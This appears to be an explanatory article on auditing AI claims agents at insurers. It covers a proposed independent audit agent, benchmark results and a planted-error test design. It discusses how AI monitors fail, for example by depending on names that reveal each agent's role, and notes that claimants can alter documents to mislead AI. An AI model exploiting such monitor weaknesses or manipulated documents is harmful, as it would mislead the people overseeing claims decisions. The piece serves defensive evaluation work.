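Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that doesn't rely on what the other agents report about themselves. Ordinary software would store the inputs, messages, model versions and approvals. It would also rerun decisions and compare the agents' records with outside ones, such as a broker's statement. A language model with read-only access to this evidence would flag what needs attention, put events in order and draft findings, citing the records behind each finding and grading how independent that evidence is. A person in internal audit, or a supervisor, would then sign off.

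Two of their rules matter most for a claims team. The audit agent should use a different model family from the agents it checks. To counter automation bias, the system should direct the reviewer to the cited records rather than the summary.

The proposal covers reviews of completed trades, but an insurer could divide the work the same way before it pays or refuses a claim. Software would fetch Laura's policy, her claim form and the electricity company's outage record. The audit agent would draft a note about the conflicting dates and link to the page of the weather record that shows the rain. A claims professional would open that page before deciding.

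Ren and colleagues haven't tested the design, and some of the research they cite suggests that the drafting could be its weak point. On Who&When, a benchmark built from failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive mistake in only 14.2%. In a simulation of financial rule-breaking, AI monitors relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role, and removing the names cut their detection scores by 8 to 18 points. An audit agent with similar weaknesses could send the professional to the wrong record, so the professional needs access to the whole file as well as the links.

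### Tests on insurance documents

The public tests on insurance material mostly measure AI that decides claims or extracts facts from them. *InsClaimBench* (2026) is the closest to ordinary claims work. It contains 3,780 motor, property and health claims that GPT-5.6 Sol generated using rules drawn from policies, laws and experts' knowledge. Six models, several of them cheaper versions, judged whether each claim was payable and how much the insurer owed.

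The six models were right about whether to pay in 74.2% to 80.2% of cases, and right about both the decision and the amount in 47.5% to 73.2%. Human claims experts, who reviewed about a tenth of the claim families, made the right payment decision 96.8% of the time. The models in the University of St. Gallen working paper did much better than these six, assessing simple claims almost perfectly, so an insurer can't assume that either result applies to its own mix of claims. All six models were weakest at working out what happened and what caused it, which is the central question in the dishwasher claim.

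The models also answered yes-or-no questions about each file, such as whether the customer had disclosed a fact truthfully. The best accuracy on these questions was 95.5%, but no model answered every question correctly in more than 36.9% of files. Each file has about 23 questions, so if errors were independent, a model with 95.5% accuracy would get every answer right in about 35% of files (0.955^23). An audit agent that checked findings with the same accuracy would make at least one mistake in most files. The models also sometimes reached the correct payout despite wrong findings, so an insurer that tests only the final amount will overestimate its agents' accuracy.

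In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested a task further from auditing. They had a model extract facts such as injury severity from synthetic claim files with medical notes and phone calls. Two clinicians rated its accuracy at least 4 out of 5 in every category. The researchers warn that their safeguards can't fully prevent coherent but wrong answers.

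In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini graded the work of agents that help decide whom to insure. It agreed with a human expert on more than 95% of a sample of 100 records, but it was given the correct answers, which an audit agent does not have for a new claim.

Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, used AI to pick out passages from 56,198 web pages for expert review. In 87% of 35,998 review records, software located the passage the AI quoted. Two models agreed on 75.8% of 182 sampled cases. Möller notes that agreement between models doesn't show that either is correct, and that a genuine quotation can support a wrong conclusion.

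### A test an insurer could run

An insurer could measure its own audit agent on claims it has already closed, so that the test doesn't affect any customer:

1. Choose 600 closed claims and have two professionals decide each one from the original documents, resolving any disagreement.
2. Plant an error in 150 of them by changing what one of the AI agents reported, while leaving the original documents alone. Half the errors should lead to a wrongful refusal or reduction, and half to a wrongful payment.
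3. Run the audit agent on all 600 files and keep the summaries it writes.
4. Ask other professionals to review the files with no summary, with the summary, or with a summary that links each statement to its source record.

The first step is necessary because old files don't reliably contain the right answers. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), which used about two million vehicle warranty claims, found many with well-structured text that didn't describe the actual repair. Some of the planted errors should copy real mistakes by the insurer's agents. Claimants can also manipulate documents to mislead AI, so the test should include a few altered documents.

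All the reviewers should see the agents' proposed decision and be able to open the original documents, so that only the summary differs between the three conditions. Thirty reviewers could each review 20 files in each condition without seeing any file twice. At five minutes a file, their 1,800 reviews would take 150 hours. If the professionals in the first step spent ten minutes on each file, they would need another 200 hours. At AUD 60 an hour, the whole test would cost about AUD 21,000 in staff time.

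Each condition would include 150 reviews of files with planted errors, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 60% to 75%. Detecting smaller differences would take more files. The insurer should also record how often reviewers changed a correct recommendation, how long they took and which documents they opened, and separate the results for refusals and payments. Because a quarter of the files contain errors, reviewers may be more alert than usual, so the insurer should check the results afterwards by planting a few errors in everyday work.

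The insurer should also separate the errors that the audit agent flagged from those it missed. Suppose reviewers without a summary catch 90 of the 150 errors, while reviewers with one catch 90% of the errors the agent flags but only 20% of the others, because they stop looking. If the agent flags 80% of the errors, reviewers with a summary catch 114, 24 more than those without. If it flags 40%, close to the share that disagreement between two models exposed in the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, they catch only 72. The summary starts to help once the agent flags about 57% of the errors. Links could lower that threshold by getting reviewers to read the documents. With an agent that flags 40%, reviewers would catch about 95 of the 150 errors if links helped them catch 45% of those the agent missed.
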